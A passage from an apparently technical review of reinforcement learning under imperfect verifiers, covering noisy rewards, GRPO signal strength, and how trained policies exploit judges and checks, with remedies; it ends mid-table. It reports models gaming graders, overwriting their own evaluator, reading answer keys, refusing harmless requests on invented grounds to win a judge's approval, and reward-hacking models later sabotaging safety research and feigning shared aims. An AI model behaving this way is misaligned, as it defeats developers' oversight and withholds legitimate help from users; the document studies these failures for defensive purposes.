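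Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, measured two verifiers on MATH500, and Gupta and Joshi report the error rates:

| Verifier | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |

On average, the language model preserves about half of the difference in reward between right and wrong attempts, and this fraction is called J. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors also change. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the training signal, as a fraction of its error-free strength, as J times the standard deviation of the correct rewards, divided by that of the noisy ones. For a policy that is right a quarter of the time, this fraction is 0.93 with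 the rule checker and 0.44 with the language model.

In the earlier example, the policy makes eight attempts at a task and two are right. If the verifier also accepts one wrong attempt, three of the eight earn a reward. The mean is 0.375, the standard deviation is 0.484, and each rewarded attempt gets 0.625/0.484, or +1.29:

| Verdicts | Right attempts | Wrongly accepted attempt | Other wrong attempts |
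|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | +1.73 each | none | −0.58 each |
| One false positive | +1.29 each | +1.29 | −0.77 each |
| One false negative | +2.65 for the accepted one, −0.38 for the rejected one | none | −0.38 each |

In this group, training encourages the bad attempt exactly as much as the good ones. Learning still works over many groups if right attempts earn rewards more often than wrong ones. But as with filtering, false positives do the most harm when the policy rarely succeeds. With the language model as verifier, 12% of rewarded attempts are right when the policy succeeds 5% of the time, compared with 88% when it succeeds 75% of the time.

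### Slower learning or a worse result?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what happens if training continues for a long time. Let p be the policy's chance of producing a wrong answer, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. In the simplest case, p changes over time as:

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²

Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines whether the policy gets better or worse. If J is positive, p falls towards zero, and the errors affect only how long that takes.

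This result leaves out the penalty that many training programs use to keep the policy close to its starting point. With that penalty, the policy stops improving when the pull back towards the start balances the reward, and a weaker signal reaches that balance sooner. El Mansouri and colleagues give a formula for each round's success rate:

New success rate = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p₀)/p₀) exp(−J/(βσ)))

Here p₀ is the success rate before training and β is the strength of the penalty. If p₀ is 25% and β is 1, a deliberately strong penalty, repeating the calculation until it settles gives a success rate of 81% with perfect verdicts, 68% with the rule checker and 48% with the language model. As the penalty weakens, all three rates approach 100%.

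### Experiments with flipped rewards

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 programming problems and randomly changing the verdicts of the unit tests. They used no penalty and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems:

| J | False positives | False negatives | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
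| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The model improved when J was positive, barely changed when J was zero, and collapsed when J was slightly negative. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, so the experiment can't show whether the noisy runs would have caught up with more training.

The two rows with J = 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues support this with their long-run learning rates, but those rates favour a verifier with no false negatives. The model's low starting accuracy explains the difference better. The model starts at 12.8% accuracy, so when the verifier has a 70% false positive rate, only 17% of the attempts it rewards are right. The verifier with a 70% false negative rate rewards few attempts, but all of them are right, so its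 training signal is about a quarter stronger in groups of eight.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that models could tolerate many errors that reversed every test result for a whole group of attempts. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems. With correct test results, the average score late in training was 0.890. Reversing the results for up to 20% of groups lowered it by less than one point, and reversing 30% lowered it by two. At 40%, it dropped substantially. These estimates are imprecise, and at 20% the uncertainty ranges from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

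Reversing a whole group flips the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens to a share q of groups, the average signal is (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q times the original, so reversing one group in five leaves 60% of it. Plesner and colleagues found that reversing single attempts did more harm. At a rate of 10%, the final score was 0.863 with single attempts reversed, 0.883 with whole groups reversed, and 0.884 with no errors.

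Part of the difference probably comes from groups in which all eight attempts succeed, which become more common as the policy improves. If the verifier reverses all eight verdicts in such a group, the rewards are still equal and nothing changes. If it reverses only one, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.65, although it was as good as the others.

Real errors tend to affect several attempts at the same question. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a rule checker's failures within groups of eight attempts, though hard questions may account for some of the correlation. But Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a question came up, so the errors could cancel out over time, whereas a wrong answer key produces the same error every time.

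El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses from random errors. They compared correct rewards with two levels of error, testing the first two models below on school mathematics and the others on competition problems:

| Model | J = 1 | J = 0.7 | J = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
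| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

With J at 0.3, one model lost 0.2 points and another lost 27.4, so J alone doesn't predict how many points a model will lose. The training method also contributed to the drops. El Mansouri and colleagues used a penalty, stopped after a fixed number of passes through the data, and left out clipping, the usual limit on how far one update can change the policy. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring clipping in a short test raised the score with noisy rewards by about six points.

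More computation may not make up for the errors either. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics with controlled errors in the reward and increased the number of attempts per question. Even a large increase did not close the accuracy gap caused by the errors, though a longer run might.

The theory also failed outright in one case that Gupta and Joshi describe. Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on a share of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, close to the 75.9% it reached with none reversed. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

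### When cheap judges work

These experiments used artificial errors, whereas *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* used real judges on medical, legal and financial questions with rubrics. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues screened 52 models, picked 12 as judges and used those 12 to train Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Three expensive models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, graded the trained models.

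On average, training with Gemma 4 26B produced a score one point lower than training with the best judge tested. It achieved 95% of the available improvement and cut the estimated grading cost by 98.8% compared with the expensive judges. An even cheaper option achieved 82% of the improvement on average, but only 46% on the full medical test. Plesner and colleagues chose Gemma after seeing the training results, so a developer starting a new project couldn't have known to pick it. They also didn't train with any of the three expensive judges, so the study can't show that Gemma's rewards are as good as theirs.

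In the same study, training with weak judges made models worse. Qwen3 1.7B ended up well below its starting score when trained with LFM2 24B, the judge that agreed least with the expensive judges. But agreement with the expensive judges didn't reliably predict how well a judge would work for training. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with them about equally well, both scoring about 0.76 on F1, which combines precision and recall. Gemma was among the best judges for training Qwen3 8B, but when Qwen3 8B was trained on its own judgments, it ended up below its starting score.

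A judge's agreement with an expert can be a misleading guide to how well it works as a reward, because GRPO only compares answers to the same question. If the judge scores every answer 0.2 too high, its scores will differ from the expert's, but the advantages won't change. If it adds 0.2 only to long answers, its scores may differ from the expert's less often, but the policy will learn to write longer answers.

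Other studies found that poor judges held training back or reversed it. In the programming experiments, Qwen3 8B reached 0.900 when trained with the actual tests, 0.871 when a 30-billion-parameter judge predicted the test results, and only 0.704 when a 4-billion-parameter judge did. Gupta and Joshi report that in the VerifyBench study, judges with accuracy of 81% or less left a policy worse than before training, while judges with at least 92% improved it. If the errors were random, 81% accuracy would be good enough, since J would be about 0.6. The weak judges' errors therefore probably followed a pattern.

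### Errors that repeat

A wrong answer key is a simple example of a patterned error. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that earlier studies made training look robust to wrong labels because some of those labels were right. Gupta and Joshi report that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong model answers Zhu and Kang collected as labels were correct. After removing those, Zhu and Kang found that wrong labels on 10% of questions lowered the average score across five mathematics tests by 1.5 points, and wrong labels on every question lowered it by 9.8.

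*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that a label can affect training only if the policy sometimes produces the labeled answer. Suppose the right answer is 12, and of eight attempts, two give 12, three give 14 and three give other answers. If the answer key wrongly has 5,000, all eight attempts fail and the policy learns nothing from the question. If the key has 14, the three attempts that give 14 each get an advantage of +1.29 and the two right ones each get −0.77. The verifier here rejects every right answer and accepts half of the wrong ones, so J is −0.5 on this question, even if J averages well above zero over the whole training set.

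This explains much of the conflict between the studies. Random errors on a question can average out, but a wrong label that matches one of the model's common mistakes pushes the model toward that mistake every time.

Some repeated errors do less damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained three model families on programming problems whose tests accepted some wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. The wrong programs did not become more common over 800 steps. The theory predicts this because the tests still accepted right programs more often than wrong ones, which made J positive. But a developer who watched only the training reward would have thought the model was improving much faster than it was.

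False negatives can also follow a pattern. If a checker rejects every right answer in one subject, the policy has nothing to learn from in that subject, and its overall accuracy levels off. Sometimes the policy learns to avoid the rejections. Gupta and Joshi describe one that switched to Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English. The most dangerous repeated errors are false positives that the policy learns to trigger.

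### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows ρ+ and ρ−, it seems possible to undo their effect by replacing each reward r with:

(r − ρ+) / (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)

With the language model's error rates on MATH500, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.32 and a rejected one gets −0.67. The average reward is then 0.838 × 1.32 − 0.162 × 0.67 = 1 for a right answer and 0.336 × 1.32 − 0.664 × 0.67 = 0 for a wrong one, as it should be.

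Standard GRPO cancels this correction, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages with or without it. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without errors, or use Dr. GRPO, a variant that only subtracts the mean. To estimate the error rates, they set aside a fifth of the training data and corrupted half of the right answers.

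Scores improved most with AceMath-7B, a reward model that rejected 39.2% of right answers. With Dr. GRPO and the correction, Llama 3.2 1B's score on school mathematics rose from 52.5% to 59.2%. With another reward model it rose from 64.0% to 68.5%, and on programming problems it rose only from 8.6% to 8.7%.

In Dr. GRPO, the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which is 1.7 for AceMath-7B (J = 0.588), so it doesn't change which attempts training encourages. Increasing the reward's weight relative to the penalty would have the same effect, so the gains are weak evidence that the method can separate right answers from wrongly accepted ones.

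Cai and colleagues offer two corrections, one of which needs only the false-negative rate. According to Gupta and Joshi, a developer can estimate this rate during training by having a small model recheck about a tenth of the rule checker's rejections. When the checker wrongly rejected certain formats, this correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

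Both methods assume that all right answers are equally likely to be rejected and all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted. Zhu and Kang's wrong labels break this assumption. On those labels, Cai and colleagues' correction failed even with the true error rates, and only rechecking the labels helped.

### Gains from random rewards

Shao and colleagues found in *Spurious Rewards* that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A random reward has a J of zero, so it should not have improved the model. Gupta and Joshi compare three explanations for the gain.

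Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20% of the current value, a token with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4%, while one at 90% can rise to 100%. Random rewards can therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, which helps with mathematics. The Llama and OLMo models they tested had no such helpful habit and improved little or got worse.

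*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026) argues that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, the model could complete the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On new problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. In Shao and colleagues' own results, the benefit of random rewards largely disappeared on a 2025 competition, which also suggests memorization.

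*Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2026) calculates that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains. It also finds improvements in some models outside the Qwen family and attributes them to how strong the models were before training. The three studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings, so they don't settle the question.

Random rewards can still serve as a control. If a reward based on a check improves a model by 20 points and a random reward improves it by 18, the check accounts for little of the gain. This control is especially important because 44 of the 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed used a Qwen model.

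## When the trained model exploits the check

Suppose a judge scores the shop's refunds and sometimes passes a reply that merely claims the refund went through. On a refund the policy can't yet handle, seven of eight attempts fail, and the eighth passes by making this empty claim. It gets a large advantage because it is the only attempt in its group to pass. Training then makes the empty claim slightly more likely, so it appears in more groups and is rewarded more often. A rare false positive can become common this way without the model intending to cheat.

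The average reward keeps rising as the model learns to exploit the check. Moya, Thornley and Lin analyze this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) for a verifier that never rejects correct work. If the verifier accepts a share p of all attempts, and a share q of the accepted attempts are exploits, then the share of all attempts that are correct is p(1 − q). Suppose training raises p from 40% to 60% while q rises from 10% to 50%. The average reward goes up by half, but the share of correct attempts falls from 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% to 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. Exploitation can also reinforce itself, because exploits influence each update more as they make up more of the rewarded attempts.

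### What makes an error exploitable

Random errors mostly slow learning when J is positive, because nothing the policy does can make them more frequent. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared them with errors that follow a pattern. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums with decimals, where a program can check every answer exactly, and planted errors in the program's verdicts:

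| Planted error | What the policy learned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random wrong verdicts | Nothing to exploit | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in one format | To avoid the format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | To approximate | Accuracy levelled off early |
| Accepts any answer containing a polite opening word | To add the word | Accuracy levelled off early |
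| Accepts any answer containing a word linked to programming | To imitate code | Accuracy collapsed |

Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 85.6% with correct verdicts, 64.3% with the polite word and 0.6% with the programming word. Accuracy fell less with the polite word because those answers still contained mostly correct arithmetic. To use the programming word, the policy wrote imitation code followed by an arbitrary number, so every reward strengthened a way of answering that was usually wrong.

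Egashira and colleagues measure this with a trigger's conditional advantage, the average advantage that attempts containing it would get from a perfect verifier:

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) Σ A\*(y_i)

S_t is the set of attempts that contain trigger t, and A\*(y_i) is the advantage of attempt *i* under correct verdicts. In a group of eight attempts with two right, A\* is +1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If three attempts contain the trigger and one of them is right, C is (1.73 − 0.58 − 0.58)/3 = 0.19. If all three are wrong, C is −0.58.

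They then repeated the experiment with many short phrases as triggers. Common phrases with a negative C led to collapse, and common phrases with a positive C made accuracy level off. Rare phrases with a positive C also spread, because the policy learned them along with correct answers. Rare phrases with a negative C disappeared.

The verifier's error rate before training poorly predicted how the trained models would turn out. Egashira and colleagues restricted the verifier that accepted near misses to accept only those on one side of the right answer. This version accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models trained with it ended up worse, especially OLMo. A one-sided error probably pushes the policy to always overestimate or always underestimate.

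Lyu, Zhao and Qin (*Which Loopholes Get Found?*, 2026) studied flaws that real judges already had. They predict which flaw a policy will exploit first from its exposure, which is the number of attempts per training step multiplied by the chance that the policy produces a pattern and the chance that the judge accepts it. With 256 attempts per step, a pattern that the policy produces 1% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about 1.5 rewards per step. One produced 3% of the time and accepted 30% of the time earns about 2.3, so the policy should exploit it first, even though the judge accepts it half as often.

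To test this, Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with seven judges and looked for 14 patterns of worthless answer, such as meaningless symbols. The untrained model produced these in only 19 of 174,760 attempts, too few for training to reinforce, and three runs from a model without added patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. They therefore fine-tuned the model on data containing controlled amounts of these patterns. After that, the model exploited the judge in 12 of 33 runs, and the pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have predicted the right pattern in six of those 12 runs, and the model's own tendencies alone in two.

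Being more accurate on ordinary answers did not make a judge harder to exploit. One judge was right on 97.9% of ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the model it came from. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one run, because the more accurate judge passed the worthless patterns more often.

All 12 exploited runs used hard problems, which the untrained model solved about 17% of the time, and none used easy problems, which it solved 76% of the time. On average, GRPO reinforces a pattern when the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the group's responses overall. If an empty claim passes 40% of the time, training therefore reinforces it on a refund task that the policy otherwise passes 20% of the time, and discourages it on one that the policy otherwise passes 70% of the time. A developer who fills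 the training set with hard tasks to get more signal from GRPO also makes it easier for exploits to spread.

An exploit is also harder to suppress if it works on many tasks. In a small experiment on multiplication, *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) kept the false-positive rate fixed and varied how many questions shared the same wrongly accepted answer. Training suppressed that answer less when more questions shared it. If each set of programming tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* accepted different mistakes, that may be why those weak tests inflated the reward without making wrong programs more common.

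When a policy finds a flaw that works on every problem, the exploit can replace almost all ordinary answers. Gupta and Joshi describe one run in which 94% of outputs became the same stock phrase. With another judge, five of ten runs on competition mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers, and settled there within about 170 steps.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that reasons about an answer before scoring it might be harder to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce the scores, from 0 to 9, of a stronger reference judge, gpt-oss-120b. Some of these fine-tuned judges scored answers immediately, and others first wrote out reasoning in the style of the reference judge. The researchers then used each judge's scores as the reward for training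 policies on general requests, for up to 1,200 steps.

Policies soon exploited the judges that didn't reason. Most reached the maximum score from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the reference judge rose at first and then fell. This happened with every judge size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, though it took longer with larger judges. A penalty for moving away from the original model didn't prevent the exploitation.

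One of the best-scoring policies trained with a reasoning judge had learned an exploit that also worked on the reference judge, although it had never trained against that judge directly. The reference judge's scores had climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, alongside those from the training judge, so reasoning judges seemed to have solved the problem. When Liu and colleagues read the policy's outputs, they found that it was refusing harmless requests on invented grounds and adding text to persuade the judge that the refusal was right. All 100 examples they inspected did this.

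Agreement with the reference judge before training gave little warning of which judges would fail. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement:

| Judge used for training | Agreement with the reference judge | Did the reference judge also score the policies highly? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | No |
| 8B, reasoning learned without copying | 86.0 | No |
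| 4B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 89.3 | Yes |

The reference judge may have shared a weakness with the judges that had learned from its reasoning, since only those judges produced policies that it scored highly. But the exploit also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs, the Llama 3.1 8B policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored lower on the hard-prompts section, at 39.1%, and the two Qwen policies did not do as well as the Llama policy.

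Liu and colleagues had already warned the judge about such outputs in its instructions. They then rewrote the instructions to target this exploit, but the reference judge still didn't detect it. These judges date from 2025 and newer ones may resist better, but the result shows that a high score from a second judge doesn't rule out exploitation.

### Copying sources instead of answering

A judge is somewhat harder to persuade when it has documents to check against. Developers provide these documents for systems that answer questions from retrieved passages, and they commonly reward the share of sentences in an answer that the passages support. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on this reward exploit it by copying from the passages.

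A copied sentence almost always counts as supported. If a share ρ of an answer's sentences are copies, the reward is:

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

s_a is the share of the model's own sentences that the passages support, and s_c is the share of copied sentences that they support. Suppose s_a is 85% and s_c is 96%. An answer that is 40% copied earns 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.894 on average, and one that is entirely copied earns 0.96. Copying more raises the reward without making the model's own sentences more reliable.

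Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward, then tried two common remedies. One was a penalty for moving away from the original model, and the other was a penalty for copying. Exact match looks for the known correct answers in the text:

| Training | Reward | Text copied | Average length | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 words | 6.1% | 45.5% |
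| Reward alone | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 words | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a penalty for moving away | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 words | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 words | 64.5% | 20.2% |

The reward went up in every case, and exact match went down. The first penalty kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled. The copying penalty worked as intended on copying but did the most damage overall, because the model switched to refusing most questions. Sentences that added nothing to the question also became much more common. In the shop, a reward like this could produce agents that quote the returns policy accurately but never tell Mei Davis whether she will get a refund.

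Pham and colleagues then changed what earns the reward. A sentence gets credit only if the model wrote it, it adds something to the question, and the passages support it. They also compared each sentence with all the others in the group of answers, so that a copied sentence no longer benefits from a good one beside it. Across four models and five sets of questions, this reduced the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38% and produced 46% more supported sentences. Two language-model judges rated the complete answers about as good as the untrained model's. The new reward prevented the damage seen in the table, but there is little sign that it improved the answers as a whole.

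### Exploitation and wider misbehaviour

Learning to exploit a check can also change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this effect in models that had learned to exploit coding tasks in production reinforcement learning. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models went on to cooperate with malicious actors, sabotage safety research and pretend to share their developers' aims.

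Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and hinted at the exploits in the prompt. These conditions make exploitation far more likely than in ordinary training. Afterwards they tested the models with an automated audit and two staged scenarios, one of which gave the model a chance to use blackmail to block a new monitoring system. Misbehaviour increased as the models learned to exploit the tests, but not in runs where they never learned to.

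The most reliable remedy in Anthropic's study was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this setting. The model still learns to exploit them, but it may be less likely to associate this with being a badly behaved assistant. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, inoculated models misbehaved about as little as models that had never learned to exploit anything. However, they cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit.

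Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the same idea in advance, by training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented exploitation as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke favourably of the idea, even when challenged. But after reinforcement learning it scored higher for misbehaviour (0.37 to 0.55) than exploiting models that had not seen the documents (0.25 to 0.36), so the views it had expressed were a misleading guide to its behaviour.

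In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) argue that common remedies can hide the problem. They fine-tuned models on examples of bad behaviour instead of using reinforcement learning. When a fifth of the examples were insecure code and the rest were harmless conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions, but 22.3% of its answers were harmful when it was asked to format them like the code in the training data. After inoculation prompting, prompts that resembled the inoculation could bring the bad behaviour back, even if they meant the opposite. The effect was weaker but still present when the model had written its own training examples, which is closer to reinforcement learning.

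The evidence that exploiting the check can lead to wider misbehaviour is stronger than the evidence that any method can contain it. Safety tests that look nothing like the training tasks may miss the misbehaviour altogether. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) finds that cheating can also spread without training, when agents copy it from one another.

### Remedies tested during training

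Most proposed remedies have had little testing. In a survey of work up to September 2026, Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tried a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

**Retraining the judge.** A developer can collect the worthless answers that a judge accepts and fine-tune the judge to reject them. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, this reduced the average number of false positives during a training run from 655 to 42. It also prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. But a new search found other answers that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Lyu and colleagues also found that when they blocked a single pattern with a rule, the policy went on to exploit another pattern in all four runs. Exposure correctly predicted the new pattern in three of those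 runs. By measuring exposure again after each repair, a developer could at least see which flaw to fix next.

Rai, Singh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable*, studied agents that answer questions by writing database queries. One agent was asked to count the customers who bought groceries in 2025, but its query counted orders instead. Every customer in the database had placed exactly one order, so both counts were 10 and the wrong query passed. A stricter check ran the query on a copy of the database in which some customers had placed several orders. There the query returned 15 instead of the correct 12.

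Their stricter check runs each query on hidden copies like this one. In an audit before training, it reduced the share of deliberate exploits that earned full reward from 54.1% to 1.9%, and the share of ordinary wrong queries from 29.5% to 16.8%. It rejected none of 2,847 correct queries. Rai and colleagues then trained a 3.35-billion-parameter model with a milder version that gives partial credit. The model answered 8.4% of test questions correctly, compared with 11.7% after training with the original check, but one of the three pairs of runs went the other way, so the drop may be chance. The model rarely exploited the original check, and the two rewards differed on only about 5–7% of attempts, so the new reward had little to correct.

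A stricter check helped more where exploitation was common. Gupta and Joshi describe logic tasks in which a model was supposed to infer a general rule from examples, but the check tested only whether it labelled the examples correctly. On up to 74% of hard tasks, one trained model listed the labels instead of inferring the rule. Training with a check designed to close this loophole kept the reward close to true performance.

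**Occasional trusted checks.** Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed verifier with a perfect one on some training steps. Using it on every tenth step was enough to rescue runs that would otherwise have levelled off. By then the flawed verifier accepted nearly every attempt and so had no effect on the policy, which therefore learned from the trusted steps. Stopping collapse required the perfect verifier on every second step. In most cases, the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with right answers. In the shop, experts could serve as the perfect verifier, but having them review every attempt in half the training steps would be expensive.

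**Auditing attempts.** Finding exploits in training logs requires some outside information about which attempts are right. If six of eight refunds pass the check, the log is the same whether all six are right or three are exploits. Moya and colleagues prove that no method based only on the log can guarantee fewer exploits without also risking fewer right answers. Collecting more verdicts from the same verifier doesn't help.

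They therefore check a sample of accepted attempts for correctness and use the results to adjust each update, making exploits less likely and correct attempts more likely. The adjustment must outweigh the verifier's reward for exploits. In an experiment with a language model, correctness fell during ordinary training and rose once they added the adjustment, even though they checked only some of the attempts.

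Audits can also detect a problem without correcting it. Gupta and Joshi mention an auditing agent that had no information about the judge but still flagged all six runs in which the policy had exploited the judge.

A developer can score the model's training attempts with a second check that never affects training, and investigate when the two scores diverge. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) did this with a model that explains decisions by citing the features behind them. An exact checker scored every attempt but was not used in the reward. When the reward gave credit for citing the right features and did not penalize extra ones, the model added extra features to its explanations. Its score on the training check ended at 0.974, while its score on the exact check fell from 0.731 to 0.692. When the exact checker supplied the reward instead, the exact score rose to 0.871.

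Open-ended work has no exact checker, so *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses a panel of three strong judges from different model families. Gupta and Joshi report that with a weak judge as the reward on medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge. But even with a strong judge as the reward, judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, so the policy may have satisfied the rubric at the expense of qualities the rubric left out. A withheld measure should therefore differ from the reward both in what it assesses and in which model applies it. The exploit that Liu and colleagues found shows that a judge from another developer can share the same weakness.

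*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that simple penalties for flagged attempts left most runs still exploiting the reward, though better designs helped in some settings.

### Isolating the grader

An agent with access to files and commands may be able to alter the check or read its answer key. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the model being trained could overwrite its own evaluator. Its early attempts failed and it stopped making them, but it later succeeded, most readily when honest solutions earned little reward. One model eventually exploited the evaluator in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

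Most evidence on isolation comes from testing finished models. Gupta and Joshi report that hardening the graders of one set of agent tasks reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the success rate. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, shows that unprotected answers can inflate a benchmark score. A judge reviewed 500 passing attempts at command-line tasks and flagged 24 as exploits, concentrated on 10 of the 89 tasks. In eight of them, the agent had read the expected answer in the task's own files, and in five it had copied a published fix. Counting all 24 as failures lowered the pass rate from 70.2% to 66.9%.

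As a control, Jose and Stastny trained the same model in a version of their environment with every known loophole closed. It did not learn to exploit the tests, and the wider misbehaviour did not appear. Closing the loopholes may therefore be safer than letting a model exploit them and trying to limit the consequences, but developers have to find them first.

Isolating the shop's check would mean comparing the databases only after the agent has stopped, on a machine its tools can't reach, and keeping the expected changes there too. This would stop an agent from editing the check or reading the expected changes. It would not help with a check that accepts duplicate refunds, because an agent can trigger that error with the ordinary return tool.

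## Training the orchestrator

Even if no agent can tamper with the check on Mei Davis's refund, it produces only one result for the whole team. The orchestrator made several decisions, and its sub-agents made many more. If all the agents receive the same final reward, training can't separate good delegation from luck or penalize only the sub-agent that made a mistake.

### One reward for three agents

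Suppose the orchestrator starts three sub-agents. One looks up the order, another issues the return, and a third searches the shop's help pages and finds nothing that anyone uses. If two of eight attempts succeed, GRPO gives every token in a successful attempt the same advantage, including the tokens of the useless search:

| Sub-agent | Advantage from the shared reward | Share of the credit by contribution |
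|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order | +1.73 | 1/2 |
| Issues the return | +1.73 | 1/2 |
| Searches the help pages | +1.73 | 0 |

The last column is the Shapley value, a measure from game theory. It is the average change in the result when an agent joins the team, taken over every order in which the three agents could join. The refund needs both the lookup and the return, so whichever of those two agents joins later turns failure into success. Each joins later in half of the six orders, and the search agent never changes the result.

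Calculating these shares requires results from teams with members missing. Three sub-agents can form eight teams, counting the empty one, and ten can form 1,024. Zhang describes a method called SHARP that estimates the shares from a sample, but this still takes a lot of compute. SHARP also assumes a fixed set of agents, while many orchestrators decide during the task how many agents to start.

On average, equal credit neither rewards nor discourages idleness. If the idle search agent takes part in all eight attempts, the two successes reinforce its behavior as much as the six failures discourage it, so it never learns to be useful. The orchestrator never learns to leave it out either, because attempts without it succeed just as often on average.

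When a team succeeds, it is hard to tell whether the orchestrator needed a particular sub-agent, because the trajectory doesn't show what would have happened without it. Assigning credit is even harder in long runs. A run of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 can have up to 1,500 steps and only one reward at the end, even though a single message may have decided the result.

### Eight kinds of reward

Developers can add rewards for something narrower than the final result. Zhang sorts the rewards for agent teams into eight families, shown here with examples from the refund:

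| Family | What might earn a reward | How a policy might exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared outcome | The refund is correct | Contributing nothing and sharing the reward |
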